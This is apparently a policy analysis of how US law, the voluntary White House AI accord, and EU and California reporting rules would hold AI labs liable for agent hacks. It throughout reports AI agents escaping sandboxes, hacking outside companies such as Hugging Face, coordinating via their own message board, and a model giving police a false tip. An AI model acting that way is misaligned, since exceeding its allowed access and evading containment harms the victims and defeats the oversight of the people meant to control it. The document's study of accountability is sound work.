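The comparison with AI is a good one because a lab may cut its testing short when a competitor is about to release a model, and if every lab does this, none gains a lasting advantage. The ban on unfair methods of competition is separate from the ban on unfair practices, so the FTC would not have to meet the three-part test for consumer injury. But the candy makers chose to sell lotteries, whereas no lab set out to compete by hacking other people's systems. The FTC would therefore have to argue that rushed testing is itself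 the unfair method, a question no court has decided. Even if it won, *AMG* would limit the money it could collect.

Khan thinks the country needs more than existing law. On October 4, after the labs signed their voluntary accord at the White House, she called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and urged Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wants officials to enforce current law while Congress works on something better, whereas Ferguson wants to see current law fail before new legislation is considered.

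### Bills on civil liability

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make these lawsuits easier.

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the oldest of the current proposals, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A business that deploys an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the business from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, as Barnes & Thornburg explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *AI LEAD Act*, also has a title on "unconscionable" limits on liability, which could matter to a customer like PocketOS.

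The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. The draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

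| Proposal | Status when announced | Main change for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | A federal right to sue over careless design, missing warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | A duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal, October 2026 | Liability under the CFAA for developers that lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agents could hack |
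| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Liability even for a developer that took reasonable care |

The CLAIM Act would help the hospital supplier most with proving its case, because the supplier would no longer need to find out what the lab's managers knew, which was the most expensive part of its claim. But the supplier would gain little unless the final text also covered financial loss. Developers have a reasonable objection, since a lab that took every sensible precaution would pay as much as a reckless one.

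The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, tried to address some of these problems in two model bills in July 2026. Its product liability bill would cancel contracts between businesses that push a frontier developer's liability onto others (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The other bill would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Hugging Face attack would fall far short of a catastrophe, so its victims would still depend on the ordinary rules.

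None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call noted that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Until Congress acts, the result of a claim may depend a good deal on the state where the victim sues.

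## The September accord and the reporting of incidents

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies and Trump signed an accord in which the companies promised to keep their AI models from hacking other people's systems. EconoTimes describes the accord as the basis for the Force's work. But no court can enforce it, and its four main commitments do not include telling a victim, the government or the public about a hack.

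### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not on the list.

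Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
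3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the response.

The first commitment fits the 2026 hacks better than criminal law does. It covers models in training, so a lab cannot defend itself by saying the model was never on sale. It also covers unintended access, whereas the CFAA requires prosecutors to prove that someone intended the access.

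Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. In 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported then that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing.

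The 2026 accord has the same gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified to audit a lab, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could therefore have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or limit the audit to the parts it expects to pass. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. Company accounts are useful to investors largely because outsiders set the rules for auditing them.

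### Which pledges can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check whether a company has set up the bodies it promised more easily than whether those bodies do their job.

| Pledge | What outsiders could check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Hacks that become public | How many escapes the controls caught or missed |
| Internal team | Whether the company has announced one | Whether managers act on its warnings |
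| Outside auditor | The auditor's name and report, if the company publishes them | What the auditor was allowed to examine |
| Board committee | Its members, if the company names them | Which reports it received and what it did about them |

Whether managers listen to the internal team may matter most. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A new team would not have helped if executives had ignored it too. But the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, so its managers do sometimes act on them.

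### "Morally binding"

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, so "morally binding" is more accurate than the comparison to a constitution, which courts apply as law. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment, lost customers and the president's anger.

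The president's anger could hurt the signatories, since the federal government buys AI and is investigating two of them. But it is hard to know what would provoke it. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology, and after the meeting he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The people involved also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps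 into law.

### Could breaking a pledge count as deception?

A company can face legal action for breaking a promise that is otherwise unenforceable. The FTC has often treated broken promises to customers as deception under Section 5. In 2014, for example, it settled a case against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily save them.

To use the accord in this way, the FTC would have to show that the pledges mattered to customers. The text would help, because the signatories wrote that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

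Some of the pledges are easier to enforce than others. The word "robust" is vague, so a lab whose agent escaped could say that its controls were robust but imperfect. The promise to hire an outside auditor is much more specific. If a lab told customers that an independent firm had audited its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. But a lab that was merely slow to hire an auditor could answer that it had not promised to do so by a particular date.

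Courts have differed on whether companies can be sued over broad promises. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a false advertising suit against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The judges thought the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everybody would follow it.

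AI companies would compare the accord to Hewlett-Packard's code. The comparison fits the promise that models will not hack well, because no lab can guarantee that, but it is weaker for the audits and board committees, which a company can arrange whenever it chooses. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, would largely decide whether to bring such a case.

### The three subcommittees

Clayton told CNBC that the Force had set up three subcommittees at its first meeting on October 15. EconoTimes lists their subjects but does not name their leaders.

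The critical infrastructure subcommittee coordinates with the private companies that own much of the country's electricity, communications and health care systems. Its natural task is to make likely targets harder to break into, so it has the least to do with holding developers responsible.

The second subject is reporting and response. It includes the Force's November discussions about getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, whichever subcommittee led them. But many victims of the 2026 agent hacks did not notice them, so the plan would cover more cases if it also included reports from developers.

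The third subcommittee, on law enforcement and responsibility, is the most closely connected to Clayton's warning about accountability. It needs prosecutors, but Trump did not name the Attorney General among the Force's leaders. In early November the Justice Department partly filled that gap by creating its own AI task force. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that this group would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement and be the department's main link to the Force. "Misuse" usually means that someone has used AI to do harm, so the group may focus more on criminals with AI tools than on labs that lose control of their agents.

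This work was still preparatory, and the Force had until February 2027 to finish its review. Gold reported that assessments of Clayton in Washington were mostly positive by mid-October, but that was only days after the first meeting.

### One agent hack, step by step

The table shows how the accord and ordinary American law would apply to the earlier example of the escaped agent that copied a hospital supplier's customer list. In this example, the lab has signed the accord and nobody has been hurt.

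| Step | Deadline | Goodwill or legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab notices the escape | None | Goodwill: the accord's pledge to monitor models |
| The internal team stops the agent and reports to the board committee | "Promptly", without a number of days | Goodwill: the accord |
| The lab tells the supplier | None | Goodwill: not among the accord's four commitments |
| The lab tells the FBI, CISA or the Force | None | Goodwill: not among the four commitments |
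| The supplier tells people whose personal data the agent copied | Depends on the state | Legal duty, if the data is of a kind the state's law protects |
| The FBI or FTC investigates | None | Officials decide, but the lab must answer a valid subpoena |
| The outside auditor examines what went wrong | None | Goodwill: the accord |
| The public learns of the hack | None | Goodwill, unless a lawsuit, an official or a leak reveals it |

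The legal duties in this table depend on earlier steps that are voluntary. The supplier must notice a break-in before it can warn its customers, and the FTC is unlikely to demand records of a break-in it does not know about.

Voluntary disclosure has sometimes been quick, as when OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had good reason to come forward before somebody else named it. There was no such pressure in the RubyGems case, and outside researchers revealed the agents' likely role.

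Congress could force AI companies to disclose more. Johnson reported on December 2 that House Democrats planned to investigate the companies. The Democrats are due to take control of the House in January and will then be able to subpoena internal records. However, congressional investigations tend to concentrate on famous cases, so they may not cover the supplier's, which is not well known.

### Binding duties in Europe and California

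The European Union and California both require AI developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act applies to companies, including American ones, that offer models in Europe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
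| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
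| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |

A separate code of practice defines the EU's phrase "without undue delay" more exactly. Companies that follow the code make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way for a company to show that it is complying with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

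The AI Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules would not usually apply to a lab's hacking test.

California's triggers for reporting are narrow. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the dozens alleged in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI would not have qualified unless someone was hurt.

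SB 53 would also not require a developer to report that a foreign spy had copied a frontier model's weights, unless the theft led to death or injury. The EU code treats stolen weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days. So California, the US state where several frontier labs have their headquarters, requires less reporting of the espionage Clayton warned about than the EU code does.

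SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can penalize them for breaking it or making materially misleading statements about it. This gives a company's written promises some of the legal force that the accord lacks. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models that are not on sale.

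The public would still learn little about incidents, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report, but the hospital supplier would not find its own case in such a summary.

### Would a lab have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI could have argued strongly that it had no duty to report in California. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The deception trigger is the closest fit, because the agents escaped their sandbox and coordinated through their own message board. But this trigger requires deceptive techniques against the developer and evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the agents' known tricks targeted computer systems, and OpenAI could say that getting past a sandbox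 is hacking rather than deception.

The European case for reporting is stronger, though OpenAI could dispute it too. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so reading Europeans' personal data without permission could count as a serious incident. If the five customer datasets that the agents reached contained no such data, regulators would have to argue that the theft of code and credentials was serious harm to property. The attack fits more naturally into the code's category of cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

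OpenAI could also point out that the AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. That might exclude the research model most responsible for the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and although OpenAI had not planned such a test, its agents attacked a real company. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

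Stricter triggers would not solve every problem, because most of the deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a lab with worse monitoring could miss an incident altogether and never have to report it. Regulators would need to require monitoring as well as reporting, since otherwise labs that monitor carefully would have more to report than labs that don't.

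The White House may also try to weaken the California law. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* listed among Trump's achievements a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from costly and inconsistent state laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the administration can challenge them in court or ask Congress to override them.

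### Voluntary testing before release

Trump's June 2 executive order created a different check, in which the government tests a model before the developer releases it. He had planned to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on May 21 but canceled the event. He told reporters he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to Newsday. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that aides later persuaded him to sign a weaker version, which cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

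The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the system with other agencies. They were to create classified tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that protect critical infrastructure.

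WIRED described this as access 30 days before public release. The order's wording differs slightly, because trusted partners may get a model well before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer only a week.

The developer's participation is voluntary at every step. The order rules out using this system to require a license or approval for new models, and it gives officials no way to stop a release if a test goes badly. Officials could warn the company privately, help likely targets prepare, or decline to buy the model. These options are useful, especially if the test reveals a flaw that banks and hospitals need time to fix.

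Early testing could also make a later negligence case easier to prove. If the NSA told a lab that its model could break out of an ordinary sandbox, the lab could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. But the results are classified, so a victim might have trouble getting them into court.

The system would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to release the research model most responsible for it, so the 30-day period before release would never have begun. The order also does not require anyone to report an escape. It set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share software vulnerabilities, but a vulnerability report only helps other organizations make repairs and does not identify whose agent has already been inside their systems.

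Clayton has had a formal part in this process only since November. The order did not name the DNI among the officials who design the tests, but it included the national cyber director, whose office Clayton now runs temporarily. The NSA's director also leads one of the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees. He can therefore ask for stronger tests or encourage a reluctant lab to take part, but he cannot require a lab to hand over a model.

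## Whether liability after the harm is enough

The Trump administration wants to let companies build AI and hold them accountable under existing law if they cause harm. This can work for a hack, but it works much less well when nobody traces the harm to the company or when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth.

Clayton's colleagues have explained the policy more fully than he has. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On October 9, a week before Clayton's CNBC interview, the Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had given police a false tip in a test.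 The Force warned that it would not accept "delayed notification", inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

### The case for relying on liability

Rules about a fast-moving technology become outdated quickly. California's SB 53, for example, covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law until the threshold changes. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so courts can expect more of a lab as better precautions become available. But courts are slow too, and a verdict on a 2026 hack might come after labs have stopped using anything like the same models.

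Liability also leaves safety decisions to the people who know the product. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this advantage in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A regulator can hardly know how likely a particular tree is to fall on a neighbor's garage, but the person cutting it down may have a good idea. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it has to set one standard for everybody, which requires too much of the safest parties and too little of the most dangerous ones. A fixed waiting period between AI models would have the same problem, since a lab with excellent containment would wait as long as a careless one.

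Liability can also be cheaper to enforce, because a court examines a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not they have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) argued that courts can therefore examine each case in more detail. After Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, a court could concentrate on the six runs that led to break-ins. An inspector trying to prevent them would not have known which of the 141,006 runs to watch.

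The last and weakest argument for relying on liability is that American labs don't need permission to train or release a model, so they lose no time to Chinese competitors. A lab that delays a test for three weeks because it fears a lawsuit loses as much time as one that waits three weeks for a regulator. If liability never slows labs down, it probably doesn't make them more careful either. It may still cause fewer pointless delays, because a lab that knows its test is safe can go ahead.

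### When the threat of paying works

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a law journal in 1984, Shavell identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
- whether it would face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run.

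The second and third are the main problems for AI. In Shavell's model, the amount a company expects to pay each year is

*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *A*)

where *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *q* the chance that the victim sues, *h* the harm and *A* the company's assets. The formula takes the smaller of *h* and *A* because a company cannot pay more than it has. Society's expected loss is simply *p* × *h*. The two amounts are equal only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full.

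Suppose a firm worth $200 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $10 billion a year. The firm can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would save society more than it cost, but the firm would lose money by buying it.

Suppose the same firm has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a hack that does $50 million in damage, which it could easily pay. If the victim always sues and wins full compensation, the firm expects to pay $5 million a year, so a $2 million safeguard is worth buying. If victims discover the firm's role in only one case in four, the expected payment falls to $1.25 million and the firm will not buy the safeguard.

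| Risk | Society's expected yearly loss | Firm's expected yearly payment | Yearly cost of safeguard | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion disaster | $10 billion | At most $2 billion | $5 billion | No |
| $50 million hack, always traced | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $50 million hack, traced one time in four | $5 million | $1.25 million | $2 million | No |

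The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A larger firm could pay more of the damages, but even Google's parent company, worth more than $1 trillion, might not be able to pay for the disaster, because its shares would be worth far less after it had caused one. The model also includes only financial incentives. Managers may be more careful than it predicts because they do not want to kill people or go to prison, or less careful if they think a competitor is about to overtake them.

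Large firms can have this problem too. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant it should not have built at all.

#### Careless firms and careful ones

The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under negligence a careful firm pays nothing. Suppose the $200 billion firm could halve its risk of a disaster by spending $1.5 billion a year on a safeguard. Under strict liability, it would not buy the safeguard, because its expected payment would fall only from $2 billion to $1 billion. Under negligence, if a court would regard the safeguard as reasonable care, the firm would buy it, because spending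 $1.5 billion would avoid the whole $2 billion.

This result complicates the case for proposals such as the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a law would help victims of ordinary hacks, but for the largest risks it could give developers less reason to be careful than negligence law does. But under negligence law, a firm that takes reasonable care can ignore the harm it still causes when it decides whether to build a dangerous model at all.

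#### Could insurance fill the gap?

A firm that might not be able to pay could buy insurance, but it has little reason to. A fair premium for full cover against the $1 trillion disaster would be $10 billion a year, and $8 billion of that would go to protecting other people from harm beyond the firm's own $200 billion.

The government could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, because they can charge careless firms more. If insurers can't observe this, a firm with full cover has less reason to take care than it did before insurance was required. An insurer could check whether a lab's sandbox was connected to the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether managers would stop a test after a warning. Insurers would also probably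 not promise to pay $1 trillion.

Another solution, suggested in the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, is to make a developer pay for creating the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when its system causes a smaller, related harm, because courts cannot make it pay after the catastrophe happens. Suppose the weakness behind the 1 percent risk of disaster in the example also causes one $50 million hack a year. A court could add $8 billion to the damages for each hack. The firm could afford that, and its expected yearly payments would roughly match the loss to society.

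The idea is clever but hard to put into practice. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and each side could easily find an expert to support its number. The extra $8 billion would also be 160 times the actual harm. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, so Congress or the courts would need to find a new legal basis for such awards.

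### Harm that nobody traces

Undetected harm is a more immediate problem, because several victims of the 2026 hacks did not notice the agents in their systems. The hacks by Google's Gemini in May became public only in September, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Uren cites.

Even a victim who does sue may recover little. The hospital supplier in the earlier example lost $380,000 and won $60,000, or about 16 percent. If other victims recovered the same share and only one in four sued, the lab would pay about 4 percent of the harm it caused. It would expect to pay only about $200,000 a year for the $50 million hack in the table, so it would skip almost any serious safeguard.

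Courts could correct for victims who never sue by increasing the damages in the cases they hear. If only one victim in four sued, damages of four times the loss would restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm. But a court cannot know how many hacks went unnoticed. Higher damages would also give a developer more reason to keep quiet, because searching its own records and telling every victim would lead to more lawsuits than not looking.

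A duty to search and report would complement liability. The government would only have to make sure that victims learned enough to sue, without deciding how labs should build their sandboxes. The Force asked for prompt notification in its October 9 statement, but a lab with something to hide could ignore the request.

### Amodei's proposal

In Shavell's 1983 model, a combination of rules and liability usually works best. In his numerical example, the parties' accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. When each party had $80,000 and faced a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability alone worked better than a rule alone, but adding a modest rule to liability improved the result further. When each had only $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, adding liability to the rule brought no improvement.

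Anthropic's chief executive also wants both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation for frontier AI with five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better models with little human involvement. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
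5. The government would be able to block training that was too risky.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes Amodei's view that safety needs "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules". Under Amodei's plan, a company that complied with the new law could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself. But he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company is encouraging other labs to race.

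A power to block training would, in principle, solve the problem of the $1 trillion disaster. If the firm could not train its next model without the $5 billion safeguard, it would have to buy the safeguard or give up the model, whatever the size of its assets. Evaluators inside the labs could also notice hacks that would otherwise remain secret.

Officials might block the wrong models because they know much less about them than the labs do. Amodei's assessments and outside tests would reduce that disadvantage but not remove it. But the government may know things that a lab does not, such as the results of classified tests or a competitor's mistakes. Shavell extended his model to cover this possibility and found that regulation becomes more useful when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

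Amodei does not want a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it can be built safely. Anthropic has taken some of the steps voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay to the company's next model, which Amodei put at six weeks or more.

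*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, but some senators already had similar ideas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, a step Amodei mostly opposes. Depending on the final wording, the bill could make the industry safer but deprive victims of a useful state law.

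### Clark, Wheeler and Sacks

Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, called for regulation on October 16, the day Clayton went on CNBC. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, Clark compared AI companies without robust legislation to a race car on the streets at night without brakes. He also called it remarkable that the law regulated his children's toys more than superintelligence, according to AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

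Clark's toy comparison shows that safety rules and lawsuits can coexist, since toymakers are subject to both. The comparison is limited because regulators know that small parts can choke a child and can measure those parts, but they have no equally simple test for whether an agent will leave its sandbox.

Clark added that Trump opposed regulation but China did not. This is a fair reply to people who think any rule would give China the lead, but Chinese rules might be easier to satisfy, or officials might enforce them less strictly against companies they want to succeed.

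In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that labs must be made to take decisions in the public interest. The worked example supports him, because refusing the $5 billion safeguard is a sensible decision for the firm's shareholders. Clayton could answer that he is not relying on self-regulation, since courts can punish a careless lab. That answer holds only for harms that reach a court and that the lab can pay for.

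Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Established companies can benefit from expensive rules because new competitors have less money to comply with them. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while a lab with $200 million would spend half.

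A speed limit could also protect the leading companies by making it harder for others to overtake them. Anthropic is one of them, and Amodei acknowledges that its strategy of influencing other companies works better when it is ahead. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to set the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

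Some details of the plan do not fit the accusation. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably not ask to remain liable after complying with the law or to let states impose stricter rules, and it would have little reason to delay its own training. But Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

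That threshold would leave Anthropic free to release most models, which suits the company. It is also defensible under Shavell's theory, since liability works worst for the largest harms. But it would not have covered a hack like the one at Hugging Face unless officials saw the hack as evidence of a much larger danger. Sacks is right to be suspicious of a company that helps write its own rules. That is a reason for Congress to check each rule carefully, but it does not show that liability would be enough without rules.

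### The antitrust request

In September, Amodei requested an antitrust waiver so that the labs could slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom" and said companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for a waiver. Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Four consumers used the companies' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, of illegally agreeing to slow down. Similar statements do not prove an agreement, since each company may have its own reasons for caution, but the case shows why a lawyer might advise a lab not to discuss its release dates with competitors.

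FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. He did not name Anthropic, and he noted that Trump would set the government's AI policy. Godoy reported that his remarks were the first public sign of the administration's view. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the administration was describing the exemption request as digging a moat.

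Ferguson has good reason to worry about combining regulation with an exemption, because regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with each other. Customers might then pay more for older models, and it would be hard to tell whether companies were delaying new ones for safety or for profit.

Critics outside the administration agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and suggested ways to structure safety talks without one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether such cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell labs, for instance, that they may share details of a sandbox flaw but may not agree on when to release their next models.

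Binding rules would make much of the request for an exemption unnecessary. If Congress required every lab to wait 60 days, the labs would not have to agree with each other to wait. Ferguson's objection to an exemption is therefore a weak argument against regulation, and may even support it. Without an exemption or binding rules, each lab has to decide how much business it is willing to lose for safety.

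### Clayton's 2023 view of enforcement

In 2023, when he was out of office, Clayton complained on CNBC about government agencies that brought "cases they think they’re going to lose" to change how they regulated. He asked viewers to imagine being the target of such a case. Blockworks' *Former SEC Chair Jay Clayton takes aim at regulation by enforcement* notes that he did not name the SEC, his old agency, which had recently sued the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase.

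Relying on existing law now does not necessarily contradict this. Clayton objected to cases that the government expected to lose, and he had brought many cases himself, some of them contentious. In December 2020, during his last days as chairman, the SEC sued the cryptocurrency company Ripple under securities laws from the 1930s, and a judge later rejected part of the case.

Whether Clayton is consistent depends on which cases the administration brings. A deception case against a lab that lied about its safeguards would use settled law, and the government could expect to win. Prosecuting OpenAI for hacking Hugging Face would be much closer to what he criticized, because the CFAA requires intent and there is no public evidence of intent. If he wants to punish careless labs without bringing a case the government will probably lose, he should ask Congress to change the law.

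The Force's October 9 warning is harder to defend by his 2023 standard. The Force told companies it would not tolerate "delayed" notification, but did not give a deadline or identify a law that required them to notify anyone. A company could learn what "delayed" meant only when an agency took action against it. A short reporting rule, with a deadline and a list of reportable incidents, would be fairer to companies and more useful to victims.

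### Staying ahead and holding companies to account

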